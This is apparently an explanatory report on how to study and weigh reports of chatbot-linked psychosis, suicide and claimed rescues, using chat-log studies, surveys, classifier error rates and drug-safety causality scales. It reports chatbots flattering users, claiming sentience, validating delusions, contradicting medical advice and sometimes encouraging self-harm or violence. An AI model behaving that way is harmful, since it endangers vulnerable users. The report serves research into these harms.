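People who sort user posts into categories normally reach moderate agreement. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) had three people mark passages in 100 Reddit posts about AI and mental distress. Their agreement, by a measure similar to kappa, was 0.56 for broad categories and 0.48 for narrow ones, and the researchers declined to treat the categories as a reliable classification. The level of agreement also depends on the statistic used. In *Like a Therapist, But Not*, Aghakhani and Rezapour (2026) obtained kappas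 between 0.37 and 0.60 on a sample of Reddit posts, but 0.64 to 0.94 on the same posts with Gwet's AC1, which falls less when categories are rare.

When two readers classify each report, an analyst can show the uncertainty by publishing two counts. The narrow count includes only reports that both readers marked "present", and the wide count adds those that either reader thought possible.

### "Not mentioned" and "absent"

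Morrin and colleagues used four codes: present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned and explicitly absent. Many databases allow only yes or no, so anything a report doesn't mention is recorded as a no.

Of the 185 accounts, 8 described a recovery, 30 described continuing symptoms, and the outcome is unknown for the other 147. Counting the unknown cases as people who had not recovered would produce a misleading figure of 96% without recovery.

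Leaving a question off a form can also distort the counts. The clinicians found an earlier psychiatric diagnosis in 55% of first-hand accounts and 9% of second-hand ones, but the form for relatives had no question about earlier diagnoses. A blank on that form therefore doesn't mean the person had no psychiatric history. The combined figure of 32% is probably too low, and it shouldn't be used to argue that chatbots mostly affect people who were previously well.

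Forum posts have even more gaps because posters don't fill in a form. In 700 of the 5,126 posts that Aghakhani and Rezapour analysed, the poster mentioned an intention to keep using AI for support, and in 186 an intention not to. The other 83% contained no indication either way.

### What users report and what relatives report

The Human Line accounts also differ greatly depending on who wrote them:

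| Feature coded as present | First-hand (95 accounts) | Second-hand (90 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Social isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Loss of insight | 22% | 60% |
| Relationship breakdown | 19% | 48% |
| Suspected first episode of a mental illness | 32% | 59% |
| Delusions | 48% | 62% |
| Admission to hospital | 20% | 22% |
| Chatbot validated the person's beliefs | 38% | 26% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21% | 1% |

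Morrin and colleagues suggest two reasons: impaired insight may keep people from reporting their own delusions, and relatives may write mainly about the more severe or conspicuous cases. The figures for hospital admission are nearly the same in both groups, which is some evidence against severity being the whole explanation.

The form's wording probably explains much of the gap in reported isolation between second-hand and first-hand accounts. Relatives had to say whether the person had withdrawn from real-world relationships, and isolation appeared again in the checklist of harms. Another question was whether the person had described the AI as conscious or alive. That belief appears in 46% of second-hand accounts and 17% of first-hand ones.

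The accounts also depend on what each writer could observe. A wife may notice that her husband has stopped coming to dinner but never see the messages in which a chatbot urged him on. That would explain why 20 users and only one relative described the chatbot encouraging harm. The two groups also consist of different people, with a median age of 30 in the first-hand accounts and 38 in the second-hand ones. Of the 13 people under 18, 12 were in the first-hand group. To find out how much each explanation contributes, researchers would need both a first-hand and a second-hand account of the same case.

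Until someone collects such pairs, researchers should count the two kinds of report separately. Otherwise, if a support group recruited more relatives one year, isolation would appear to have risen sharply.

### What chat logs add

Researchers can determine whether a chatbot encouraged harm by reading its messages. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained the logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. One had died by suicide. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o.

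The researchers, who included a psychiatrist, read samples and drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots wrote. There were too many messages to code by hand, so they used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. It received each message with the three before it and rated how well each code fitted on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers then coded 560 examples themselves. The kappa for agreement between them and the model was 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the researchers, but for one code it was only 0.08.

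Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 10%. After users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases according to the paper's summary, but in 17% according to the text of its results.

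Few relatives could have reported any of this. Logs also have dates, so they can show whether a delusional idea appeared first in the user's messages or in the chatbot's. But they rarely show what happened offline, and they may cover only part of someone's chatbot use. Moore and colleagues had no data on users' diagnoses or health outcomes.

The larger gap is the lack of a comparison group. The researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion, so all 19 people show delusions because of how the sample was chosen. They also had no logs from ordinary users. If chatbots attribute great significance to a third of everybody's ideas, that flattery would not by itself explain why these 19 people became ill. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message of romantic interest, which could mean that romance kept people talking or that people who were already absorbed turned to romance.

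Nobody has published a similar study of rescues, though the method would work for them. Researchers could use chat logs to check whether a user told the chatbot about a suicide plan, how it responded, and whether the user came back the next morning.

### Searching millions of posts

Most people who post about a chatbot never fill in a form, so researchers search for their posts. Aghakhani and Rezapour started with 4.7 million posts from 47 Reddit communities on mental health, written between November 2022 and August 2025. Removing duplicates, deleted posts and very short ones left 3.5 million. They used a small language model to find AI-related words in a random sample and reduced these to 146 search terms. Searching for those terms narrowed the collection to 572,734 posts. The same model then picked out 6,206 that described using AI for therapy or emotional support. Dropping advertisements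 and irrelevant posts left 5,126, or about one in 690 of the 3.5 million.

Even these posts did not all describe cases. In 1,521 of them, the writers asked for advice or other people's experiences. Positive posts outnumbered negative ones by 1,782 to 1,120, but half of all posts mentioned a risk or limitation, most often dependence. Sorting by sentiment could therefore miss some harms, as it could with the admiring emails to Sam Altman.

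Life-or-death cases are much rarer than posts about emotional support, and rarity defeats classifiers that look excellent on paper. Take 1,000,000 posts, of which 100 describe a true case. A classifier has a sensitivity of 95%, so it finds 95% of true cases, and a specificity of 99%, so it correctly rejects 99% of the rest:

true cases found: 100 × 0.95 = 95

false alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

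share of flagged posts that are true: 95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

A classifier's precision is the share of the cases it flags that are real. A newspaper that reported all 10,094 flagged cases as AI-related suicide attempts would overstate the number by a factor of about 100. Raising precision to about half would require a specificity of 99.99%.

The search is still useful if people read the posts it finds. At a minute each, one person could read all 10,094 in about 168 hours, or roughly a month of work, while the original million would take about eight years. A second classifier could shorten the list, but it will tend to make the same mistakes as the first, because fiction, jokes and song lyrics about suicide resemble real cases.

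Moore and colleagues read every message their model had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. The logs came from people in serious trouble, who send such messages relatively often. The model's precision would be much lower among ordinary users.

Missed cases are harder to find than false alarms. To test their filter, Aghakhani and Rezapour checked 100 posts that the model had accepted and 100 that it had rejected, and agreement was high. But even if all 100 rejections had been correct, by the rule of three up to 3% of all rejected posts could still be relevant. The model rejected roughly 566,000 posts, so it could have missed about 17,000, nearly three times as many as it found. A search that seems accurate in testing may therefore give a poor estimate of the total.

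*Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026) reports that language models found more of the relevant posts than lists of search terms did, though sometimes with more false alarms. They found more because nobody had to list every misspelling, slang term and code word in advance. People who write about suicide also use code words, often to get past moderation.

Automated searches can work better as an alarm than as a way of counting cases, because an alarm can tolerate some misclassified posts as long as the error rate stays steady. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), Dai, Garcia and colleagues tracked topics in 137,154 posts from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. The shares of posts about therapy and about emotional attachment began to rise soon after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Run on the old data, their monitoring method would have raised an alert by October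 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged a problem.

Searches of forum posts can still miss the worst cases. To keep out spam, Dai and colleagues dropped posts with fewer than two comments, which would also have removed a desperate post that nobody answered. People also post about what seems new or upsetting, so a topic can fade from a forum while the behaviour continues. In *Pharmacovigilance in the digital age*, FDA researchers Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) review social media as a source on drug safety and recommend checking anything found there against conventional data. They add that platforms have restricted researchers' access to posts, which makes such searches harder to repeat.

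### Invented and machine-written reports

Some reports are false. A developer can post an advertisement disguised as a grateful user's story, and a critic can invent a death. Advertisements and irrelevant posts made up 17% of the 6,206 posts that Aghakhani and Rezapour's model had accepted.

Software that detects AI-written text cannot settle whether a person wrote a particular post, so a flag alone is not enough reason to discard a report. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) used such software to score 274,411 posts. The share flagged as AI-written had risen 2 to 3 percentage points more in communities where people seek information than in hobby communities. Because detectors also flag some human writing, the researchers compared the two kinds of community so that those errors would cancel out, which works for large groups but not for single posts.

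Machine-written reports can also be true, because some users will ask the chatbot to help them describe what happened. Dai and colleagues found a category of long, poetic, AI-generated posts that rose along with posts about attachment and AI sentience. Deleting these posts would remove reports from some of the users most likely to be in trouble.

An investigator can test a report by checking whether the writer's account existed before the event, whether the dates fit the model's release, and whether the writer responds to questions and gives consistent details. The company's own copy of the conversation is stronger evidence than a pasted transcript, which is easy to edit, but getting it requires the user's consent and the company's cooperation. Reports that pass none of these tests can stay on file as unverified, since most true reports would also fail some of them.

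### Privacy

Someone who posts about a suicide attempt under a pseudonym may not expect to appear in a database, and anyone can find the original post by searching for a quoted sentence. Aghakhani and Rezapour therefore paraphrase their examples and plan to share post identifiers and codes without the text, while Dai and colleagues mostly print invented posts modelled on real ones. This makes readers less likely to expose anyone, but it also prevents them from checking the coding.

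Once names are removed, investigators can no longer match duplicates or ask what happened next. Unlike forum researchers, drug regulators require an identifiable patient and reporter. For reports about chatbots, a trusted body could hold the names and contact details and give researchers only coded records. Any later contact would require the person's permission.

*Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* warns that the tools for finding posts could also be used for surveillance of the people who wrote them, and that no text analysis can establish whether someone uses opioids, since anything posted online may be untrue. An insurer or employer that searched for people who had confided in a chatbot about suicide would give everyone else a good reason to stop writing. A user's consent also does not cover everyone mentioned in a log, because people tell chatbots about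 their spouses, children and colleagues.

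## Judging whether the AI made the difference in a single case

A report can meet every part of a case definition and still leave open whether the chatbot made any difference. Drug safety assessors face this problem with each suspected reaction. Instead of answering yes or no, they grade how likely it is that the drug was responsible. One widely used set of grades comes from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), the Swedish body that runs the WHO's international drug monitoring. Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, had four assessors try it on 48 pairs of drugs and events. It has six categories:

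| Category | What the assessor finds |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing, no other disease or drug that explains the event, a convincing response to stopping the drug and, where needed, a return of the event on resuming it |
| Probable | Reasonable timing, other explanations unlikely, improvement after stopping |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but another disease or drug could explain the event |
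| Unlikely | Improbable timing, and another plausible explanation |
| Conditional | Too little information so far, with more on the way |
| Unassessable | Too little information or contradictory information, with no way to get more |

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) uses these categories for single reports. Its *Clinical assessment* says that it typically takes more than one report to identify a signal, and that the centre judges groups of reports by the Bradford Hill criteria. These criteria, which date from 1965, include whether different observers find the same effect and whether larger doses produce more of it. A report graded "possible" is therefore worth keeping, because twenty similar reports may justify an investigation that one would not.

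### Ten questions about one case

The WHO categories leave a lot to the assessor's judgement. Naranjo, Busto and colleagues tried to standardise that judgement with ten scored questions in *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (1981). The points below come from LiverTox, a US government reference on liver injuries caused by drugs, and the last column adapts each question to chatbots. "Do not know" always scores 0.

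| Question | Yes | No | For a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | Carries over |
| 2. Did the event come after the exposure began? | +2 | −1 | Carries over, since logs have dates |
| 3. Did it improve after the exposure stopped? | +1 | 0 | Usable for psychosis, but treatment often starts at the same time |
| 4. Did it return when the exposure resumed? | +2 | −1 | Usable for psychosis if the person goes back to the chatbot unprompted |
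| 5. Could other causes have produced it on their own? | −1 | +2 | Carries over, and is the hardest to answer |
| 6. Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | No equivalent in ordinary use |
| 7. Was there a toxic concentration in the blood? | +1 | 0 | No equivalent |
| 8. Was it worse with a larger dose? | +1 | 0 | Hours of use could serve, but heavy use may itself be a symptom |
| 9. Did the person react similarly to an earlier exposure? | +1 | 0 | Carries over |
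| 10. Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | Medical notes can confirm a psychosis or an attempt |

A total of 9 or more makes a reaction "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a case detailed enough to score. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis had lost 36 hours of sleep while on call and was taking a prescribed stimulant for ADHD. She began using GPT-4o, partly to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. After another sleepless night with the chatbot, she entered a psychiatric hospital, convinced that she could communicate with her brother. Doctors withheld the stimulant and gave her antipsychotic drugs, and the delusions resolved within a week. The delusions returned three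 months later, after she had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant, gone back to ChatGPT and lost sleep on a journey.

A strict assessor would give the first episode 2 points. They would add 2 for the timing and 1 for the hospital's observations, then subtract 1 because the sleep loss and the stimulant are other possible causes. Her recovery would add nothing, because the scale's instructions exclude improvement that follows treatment of the illness itself. The relapse would also add nothing, because four things had changed at once.

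A lenient assessor could reach a score of 7. The instructions say that a mere susceptibility factor is not an alternative cause. An assessor who treated the sleep loss and the stimulant as susceptibility factors, and was satisfied that nothing else explained the episode, would add 2 points instead of subtracting 1. Counting the relapse as a recurrence on re-exposure would add another 2. The woman's case is therefore "possible" or "probable" depending on whether the assessor counts the sleep loss and the stimulant as alternative causes.

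The relapse is a particular problem for the scale. By then ChatGPT had moved her to a newer model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and her second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues think this supports the possibility that the chatbot's role was coincidental. The lenient assessor would give 2 points for the relapse, even though it made the clinicians who treated her more doubtful about the chatbot's role.

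Assessors disagree about drugs too. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, seven assessors graded 37 published case reports and reached a kappa of only 0.43. Assessors often disagree about whether something other than the drug could have caused the event. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) compared an assessor who worked from AI-generated rationales with an expert consensus on 1,562 pairs of drugs and events. The two agreed on the fifth question, about other causes, 85% of the time, but the kappa was 0.27. The system's rules also classed every psychiatric disorder as a subjective symptom, not an objective sign. Under that rule, the woman's case would lose its point for objective evidence, even though hospital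 staff saw her psychosis.

### Which criteria survive the move to chatbots

Timing is easy to establish from a log but is often weak evidence of cause. A rash that appears an hour after the first tablet is suggestive because the interval is short and the tablet is new. If someone talks to a chatbot every day for a year, anything that happens to them that year will happen after a conversation. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of messages going back three months, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. The timing is consistent with the chatbot having contributed to her delusions. But she also arrived at hospital with a week of cold symptoms, a low fever, fluctuating confusion and no sleep, a combination that can point to a physical illness affecting the brain. Her doctors arranged extensive physical tests,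 which anyone assessing such a case needs before giving much weight to the messages.

Assessors should also consider drugs and alcohol. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Their diagnosis attributes the episode to a substance, but the chatbot could still have made it longer or more dangerous. An assessor should grade that possibility separately from the claim that the chatbot caused the episode.

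*An Echo Chamber of One* suggests that clinicians record how a patient responds to periods without the chatbot. Asking takes little effort and will occasionally be informative, for instance if someone improves after losing their phone and before any treatment. More often, cause and effect can run either way. People may recover because they stopped using the chatbot, or stop because they have recovered and no longer believe what it wrote. Likewise, someone who is becoming manic sleeps less and has more hours to fill, so a rise in use before an episode may be an early symptom. Sending a recovered patient back to the chatbot to see whether the delusions return would be unethical.

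An assessor can't learn anything from stopping and resuming use when the case is a death by suicide. Questions 3, 4, 6 and 7 are unanswerable, and the other six add up to at most 8 points, so no suicide could be rated "definite", whatever the log contains. A more typical case would get 2 points for timing, 1 for documentation and −1 for other causes, since most people who die by suicide had several problems in their lives. That makes it "possible", and the grade would be the same whether the chatbot had urged the person to call someone or encouraged them to die. The scale was designed for drugs, where every tablet in a packet is supposed to be the same, so it has no question about what the suspect product contained.

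Rescues fit even worse, because an attempt that someone did not make leaves no record. An assessor can still ask comparable questions about a rescue report: whether the person intended suicide before the conversation, whether that intention changed during it, and whether anything else happened that night, such as a friend phoning or the person falling asleep. Suicidal crises often pass without outside help, and this is an alternative explanation for a reported rescue in roughly the way that sleep loss is for a reported psychosis. An investigator who requires other causes to be ruled out for harms should require the same for rescues.

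### Anecdotes that settle the matter

Some single reports need no scale. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, identify four kinds of drug reaction that one well-documented case can prove:

- The drug or its breakdown product forms the injury, as when a kidney stone consists mostly of the medicine.
- The place or pattern of the injury points to the drug, as when chemotherapy leaks from a vein and damages the tissue around it.
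- A physical test reproduces the reaction, as when a patch of the drug plus ultraviolet light inflames the skin and neither does so alone.
- The patient has an infection with the same organism that the product contained.

They compare the four to catching a culprit at the scene, seeing the crime committed, re-enacting it, and finding the culprit's DNA. None of the four depends on when the reaction began or whether it stopped. They also caution that a stone with only a trace of the drug in it may have formed for other reasons, and that a definitive case proves the reaction can happen, but formal studies are still needed to estimate the risk.

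The strongest part of the argument, that kidney stones made of a drug cannot exist without the drug, does not apply to psychosis and suicide, which can occur without chatbots. The closest equivalent to DNA evidence is content in the log, such as an invented fact that a man acts on, that the chatbot introduced, and that appears nowhere else. This would prove where he got the idea, but not that he would have been well without it. The 26-year-old woman's log does not provide even this proof, because she brought the idea of her brother's digital survival to the chatbot herself.

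One poisoning case comes closer to showing that the AI made the difference. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence (2025)* describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he spent three months replacing table salt with sodium bromide he had bought online. He then came to an emergency department believing that his neighbour was poisoning him, and within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape. Bromide was once a common sedative, and in the early 20th century doctors linked it to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions.

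Two causal steps have to hold before anyone can blame ChatGPT: bromide made the man psychotic, and ChatGPT led him to take bromide.

Laboratory tests come close to settling the first question, whether bromide caused his psychosis. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the reference range of 0.9 to 7.3. He also had acne, fatigue and unsteadiness, which fit bromide poisoning, and his psychosis faded over three weeks in hospital. The evidence has gaps, since he received an antipsychotic and had several vitamin deficiencies, including a lack of B12, which can itself cause psychiatric symptoms. But two weeks after discharge he was still well without the antipsychotic. On the Naranjo questions, bromide could score 8, including a point for a toxic blood level, which can't be measured for a chatbot.

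The second step depends almost entirely on his word. His doctors had no access to the conversation and wrote that they would never know with certainty what he had read. When they put a similar question to ChatGPT 3.5, its answer included bromide, with a remark that context mattered but no specific health warning. This makes his account credible, but it doesn't show whether the answer he received concerned food or, as the doctors thought likely, some other use such as cleaning. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson, asked about the case, pointed to terms of service under which the product is not for diagnosing or treating health conditions.

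Even a complete log would not show what the man would have done without the chatbot. He had decided to give up chloride before he consulted it, and he might have found bromide through a search engine. Still, coincidence is a less likely explanation when an act is rare and closely matches what a chatbot wrote. Hardly anyone eats sodium bromide by chance, whereas many people become suicidal or psychotic every year.

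### What a transcript and a re-run can show

A transcript shows what each side wrote and in what order, so it can correct both those who blame the AI and those who defend it. According to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, Pierre has seen a handful of cases of AI-associated psychosis. In the log of the 26-year-old woman, he and his colleagues found that ChatGPT told her she was not crazy and that a door was waiting for her to knock "in the right rhythm". It also warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. She had pressed it to "unlock" more and told it to use "magical realism energy". A lawyer on either side could mislead a jury with accurate quotes from this log, so an investigator needs all of it.

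A transcript contains only the one reply the model happened to produce. Language models choose their words partly at random, and the same message can get a different answer a minute later. To find out whether a reply was typical, an investigator can re-run the model:

1. Cut the log just before the critical reply.
2. Load everything up to that point into the same version of the model, with the same hidden instructions, memory and settings.
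3. Generate the next reply 100 times.
4. Have readers code the new replies and the original together, without knowing which is which.

If 90 of the 100 new replies encourage self-harm, the maker needs to fix a systematic fault. If none do, the original was probably unusual, though by the rule of three the true share could still be as high as 3%. Rarity does not reduce the harm to the person who received the reply, and even a 1% rate would mean 10,000 such replies in a million similar conversations.

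A hundred repetitions is a practical number. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by McBain and colleagues that put 30 questions about suicide to three chatbots 100 times each, for 9,000 answers. All three chatbots declined every time to answer the questions experts had rated very high risk. Their answers to questions of intermediate risk followed no clear pattern. A critical turn is likely to be in that middle range, where a single answer is a poor guide to what the model usually does.

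Re-running can also show which part of a conversation produced a reply. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance (2026)*, a study of people whom an AI coached through a task, held the whole conversation fixed, rewrote one message from the user and generated the coach's next reply again. The researchers then repeated this with four models from three companies. They analysed the results with McNemar's test, which looks only at the pairs where rewriting changed the outcome. Suppose an investigator removes a user's request for "magical realism energy" from 100 copies of a conversation. In 88 pairs the two replies are equally encouraging or equally cautious. In 11 pairs only the original wording draws encouragement, and in 1 pair only the rewritten one does. If the request made no difference, each of the 12 changed pairs would be as likely to go one way as the other,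 and a split at least this uneven would have this probability:

2 × (12 + 1) / 2¹² ≈ 0.006

The investigator could conclude that the request affected the model's reply. Sending the same message to a newer version of the model shows whether that version would have replied differently, which is the part of the counterfactual that concerns the AI.

The method weakens after the first new reply, because the user's next message was a response to the old one. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants (2026)* used fixed scripts for the user's side and had a language model look for turns where the script no longer made sense, which flagged 55 of 750. In one, the chatbot had declined to help plan a trip because of signs of danger, and the scripted user later asked for help with the trip again. The first author judged that none of the 55 was jarring enough to affect the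 conversation. But those scripts were written to be replayed, whereas a real person in crisis who received a different answer might have logged off, argued or phoned a friend. Following the conversation any further requires a simulated user and a designed test scenario.

Investigators also choose the critical turn in hindsight, and anyone who knows the outcome can find a reply in a long transcript that seems to have caused it. Re-running several turns, including some picked at random, would show whether the chosen reply differed from the rest. This requires the model the user talked to, which is usually available only if its maker cooperates. The doctors in the bromide case queried ChatGPT 3.5 without knowing whether their patient had used that version or 4.0.

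Re-running the AI's reply, however many times, can't show what the user would have done. Even if all 100 new replies had urged the woman to stop and get some sleep, she might have ignored them, since she had already kept typing after reading that her brother could not come back.

### The thirty students who credited Replika

The best-known evidence that a chatbot has saved lives comes from a survey by Maples and colleagues, which contains no transcripts or medical records. In late 2021, the researchers emailed randomly chosen Replika users and recruited 1,006 students who had used the app for more than a month. The survey included 13 open questions about their lives and their experience with Replika. Thirty participants wrote that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One wrote that it had "almost certainly" been "solely responsible for me not taking my own life" on at least one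 occasion.

The researchers describe these statements as made "without solicitation", but the survey had asked the students about Replika's effects. Someone who has just spent half an hour considering what an app has done for them is primed to credit or blame it. The 3% who mentioned a rescue is also not a rate for all Replika users. It could be too high, because the survey excluded people who had quit in the first month or died. It could also be too low, because a student who was never asked about suicide may have had a similar experience and not mentioned it.

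The paper's results section and abstract report different outcomes. The results section describes Replika as stopping a suicide attempt in one place and contributing to the decision not to make one in another. In the abstract, 3% reported that Replika "halted their suicidal ideation". Suicidal ideation means thinking about suicide, which is far more common than attempting it. A person can keep having the thoughts without acting on them, or stop having them without ever having been close to acting. Anyone who relies on the abstract will therefore cite an outcome that the thirty students did not describe. Elbarbary and colleagues repeated the abstract's version in their own summary, although they rated the survey as a high concern for bias.

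The coding is also hard to assess. The researchers report agreement above 80% for every code, after a final check on 35 participants. If that figure is simple percentage agreement, it means little for a code that applies to only 3% of people, because chance alone would produce about 94% agreement. A sample of 35 would also contain only about one real example.

When a user typed words associated with suicide, Replika immediately referred them to a crisis line, and clinical psychologists had written scripts for common therapeutic exchanges. Some of the thirty may owe their survival to the referral or the scripts, which a company could provide without a companion that people grow attached to. Replika has also changed since 2021. According to 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Credited With Preventing Suicide. Should It Be?*, later changes to its romantic and sexual behaviour drove some users into crisis,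 and other users posted screenshots of Replikas encouraging suicide.

404 Media also found that at least one user received the survey invitation from Replika itself, that the company promoted the results, and that the lead author ran an educational AI company. These findings don't make the thirty students less truthful, but they give outsiders a reason to want someone else to repeat the survey and ask about harm.

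### From a claim to a life saved

Suppose all thirty students were honest and Replika did help each of them through a crisis. The number of deaths it prevented would still be much smaller than thirty:

deaths averted = claims × share who would otherwise have attempted × share of attempts that are fatal

Neither share is known for these students. For illustration, assume that 10% to 50% of them would have made an attempt that they did not make because of Replika, and that 3% to 8% of attempts are fatal:

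lowest: 30 × 0.10 × 0.03 = 0.09

highest: 30 × 0.50 × 0.08 = 1.2

On these assumptions, thirty claims amount to 3 to 15 suicide attempts prevented and about 0.1 to 1.2 deaths prevented. Preventing even three attempts would be well worth doing, but the headline "Chatbot saves thirty lives" would overstate the number of deaths prevented by a factor of at least 25.

National figures offer a rough check. Elbarbary and colleagues cite a US suicide rate of 14.2 per 100,000 people in 2022 and say that 5.2% of adults reported serious thoughts of suicide. That is about one death a year for every 370 people with such thoughts. If the abstract were right and Replika had only halted ideation, one would expect about 0.08 deaths in a year among thirty people. The two populations don't match exactly, and people on the verge of an attempt are at much higher risk than the average person with serious thoughts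 of suicide. But the same suicide rate makes the top of the range look doubtful. Among 1,006 people of average risk, one would expect 0.14 deaths in a year. For Replika to have averted 1.2, its users must have been at far higher risk than average, or the thirty crises must have been spread over several years.

A harm report counts for more in this calculation when the person is known to have died. Under the same assumptions, the invented chatbot's 400 rescue reports would represent 1.2 to 16 deaths averted. If all 60 harm reports concerned attempts with unknown outcomes, and 10% to 50% of those attempts would not have happened without the chatbot, they would represent 0.2 to 2.4 deaths. If five of the 60 came from bereaved parents, those five alone would represent 0.5 to 2.5 deaths, because the calculation would no longer have to allow for the chance that the person survived. It takes 25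 to 333 rescue reports to represent one death averted, whereas one report of a known death represents a full death if the chatbot caused it.

### Sincere gratitude and measured harm

People also credit human services with saving their lives. In a 2018 study of the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, Madelyn Gould and colleagues interviewed callers who had received follow-up calls from crisis centres. About 80% said the follow-up had stopped them from killing themselves. Taken literally, this would mean that four in five would otherwise have died, but even among people who have attempted suicide, the great majority never die by it. The callers were probably expressing how much the calls had mattered to them. They may also have been right that the calls helped, since *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that crisis lines reduce immediate risk.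 Such statements can correctly suggest that a service helps, but they can't be used to count the lives it saved.

People sometimes say a programme helped them when it did harm overall. The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which began in Massachusetts in 1939, tried to keep boys out of trouble. The researchers matched the boys in pairs and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would have a counsellor. For about five years on average, the counsellor visited the boy's family and arranged tutoring, medical care and summer camps. When the criminologist Joan McCord traced the men some thirty years later, about two thirds of the participants said the programme had helped them, and some believed it had kept them out of prison. But they were more likely than the untreated men to have committed a second crime, to show signs of alcoholism or serious mental illness, and to have died young.

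The men had answered McCord honestly. A man who remembers a kind counsellor and a decent life afterwards will naturally connect the two, and he can't know how his life would have gone if the coin toss had put him in the comparison group. Without that group, the men's testimony would have made the programme look like a success. A man whose life went badly might also have blamed a programme that had no effect on him, just as a family may blame the chatbot they find on a dead relative's phone.

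### What only the person can report

Testimony about a crisis still has value because the person's own account is the only direct evidence of what the crisis was like. A log contains what the person typed, but not what they had already decided, who else they could have called, or why they didn't. Often only that person knows these facts, which help in judging what would have happened without the AI.

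In May and June 2025, Ajmani and colleagues collected 53 written accounts from American adults, recruited through the charity Mental Health America, who had turned to an AI chatbot in a mental health crisis. When asked about their most memorable instance, 79% were satisfied with the interaction. The accounts are most useful for showing what alternatives people had. About a third said they had no access to a professional or a friend at the time, and a similar share feared that other people would judge them. One respondent's only support was the boyfriend they were having problems with, so without the chatbot they may realistically have had nobody to turn to that night.

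The 53 accounts are weak evidence that the chatbot rescued people from suicide. Only four respondents had been actively suicidal when they turned to it. The respondents all wrote from memory, and the researchers did not ask for transcripts of what the chatbot had written. The researchers also asked for the most memorable instance, which favours dramatic accounts over ordinary ones.

A survey by Varadarajan and colleagues covers more people at high risk. Its respondents were 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support, and 51.5% of them had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. For many, the alternative to the chatbot was waiting for a therapy appointment or turning to a friend they were reluctant to bother, which complicates the idea of the chatbot as a last resort. About 71% were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. The most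 common reason for turning to AI, selected by 62%, was not wanting to burden or worry another person, while 31% said they couldn't afford professional help.

Participants with suicidal thoughts reported about as much benefit as the others, but more harm. They more often described the AI encouraging something harmful, discouraging them from talking to other people or reinforcing an unfounded belief, and they relied on it more. This pattern would be hard to explain if people simply praised or condemned the chatbot across the board. Among the 107 participants who rated staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges as very or extremely important, 61% said AI helped with this often or almost every time. A collection of rescue stories would leave out the other 39%, for whom it helped less often. Surveys with better samples are needed to measure how often users rate such conversations as harmful.

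The survey also suggests which parts of an account deserve more trust. Nearly everyone who had seen an AI recommend professional or crisis support approved of it, but the survey detected no link between those recommendations and contacting a professional. Participants whose AI had suggested talking to a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. People already inclined to seek company may have prompted the AI to suggest it, so the link may not be causal. Still, people can report whether they contacted a friend more reliably than what they would have done without the chatbot.

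To answer "Did the chatbot save your life?", a person has to judge what would have happened without it, and their answer is likely to reflect how they feel about the chatbot today. It is better for interviewers to ask what the person had planned before the conversation, what they did during it and straight afterwards, who else was awake, and how earlier crises had ended. If someone says they rang their sister because the chatbot suggested it, an investigator can look for the suggestion in the chat log and the call in the phone records, and can ask the sister what she heard.

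## Comparing reports with the number expected by coincidence

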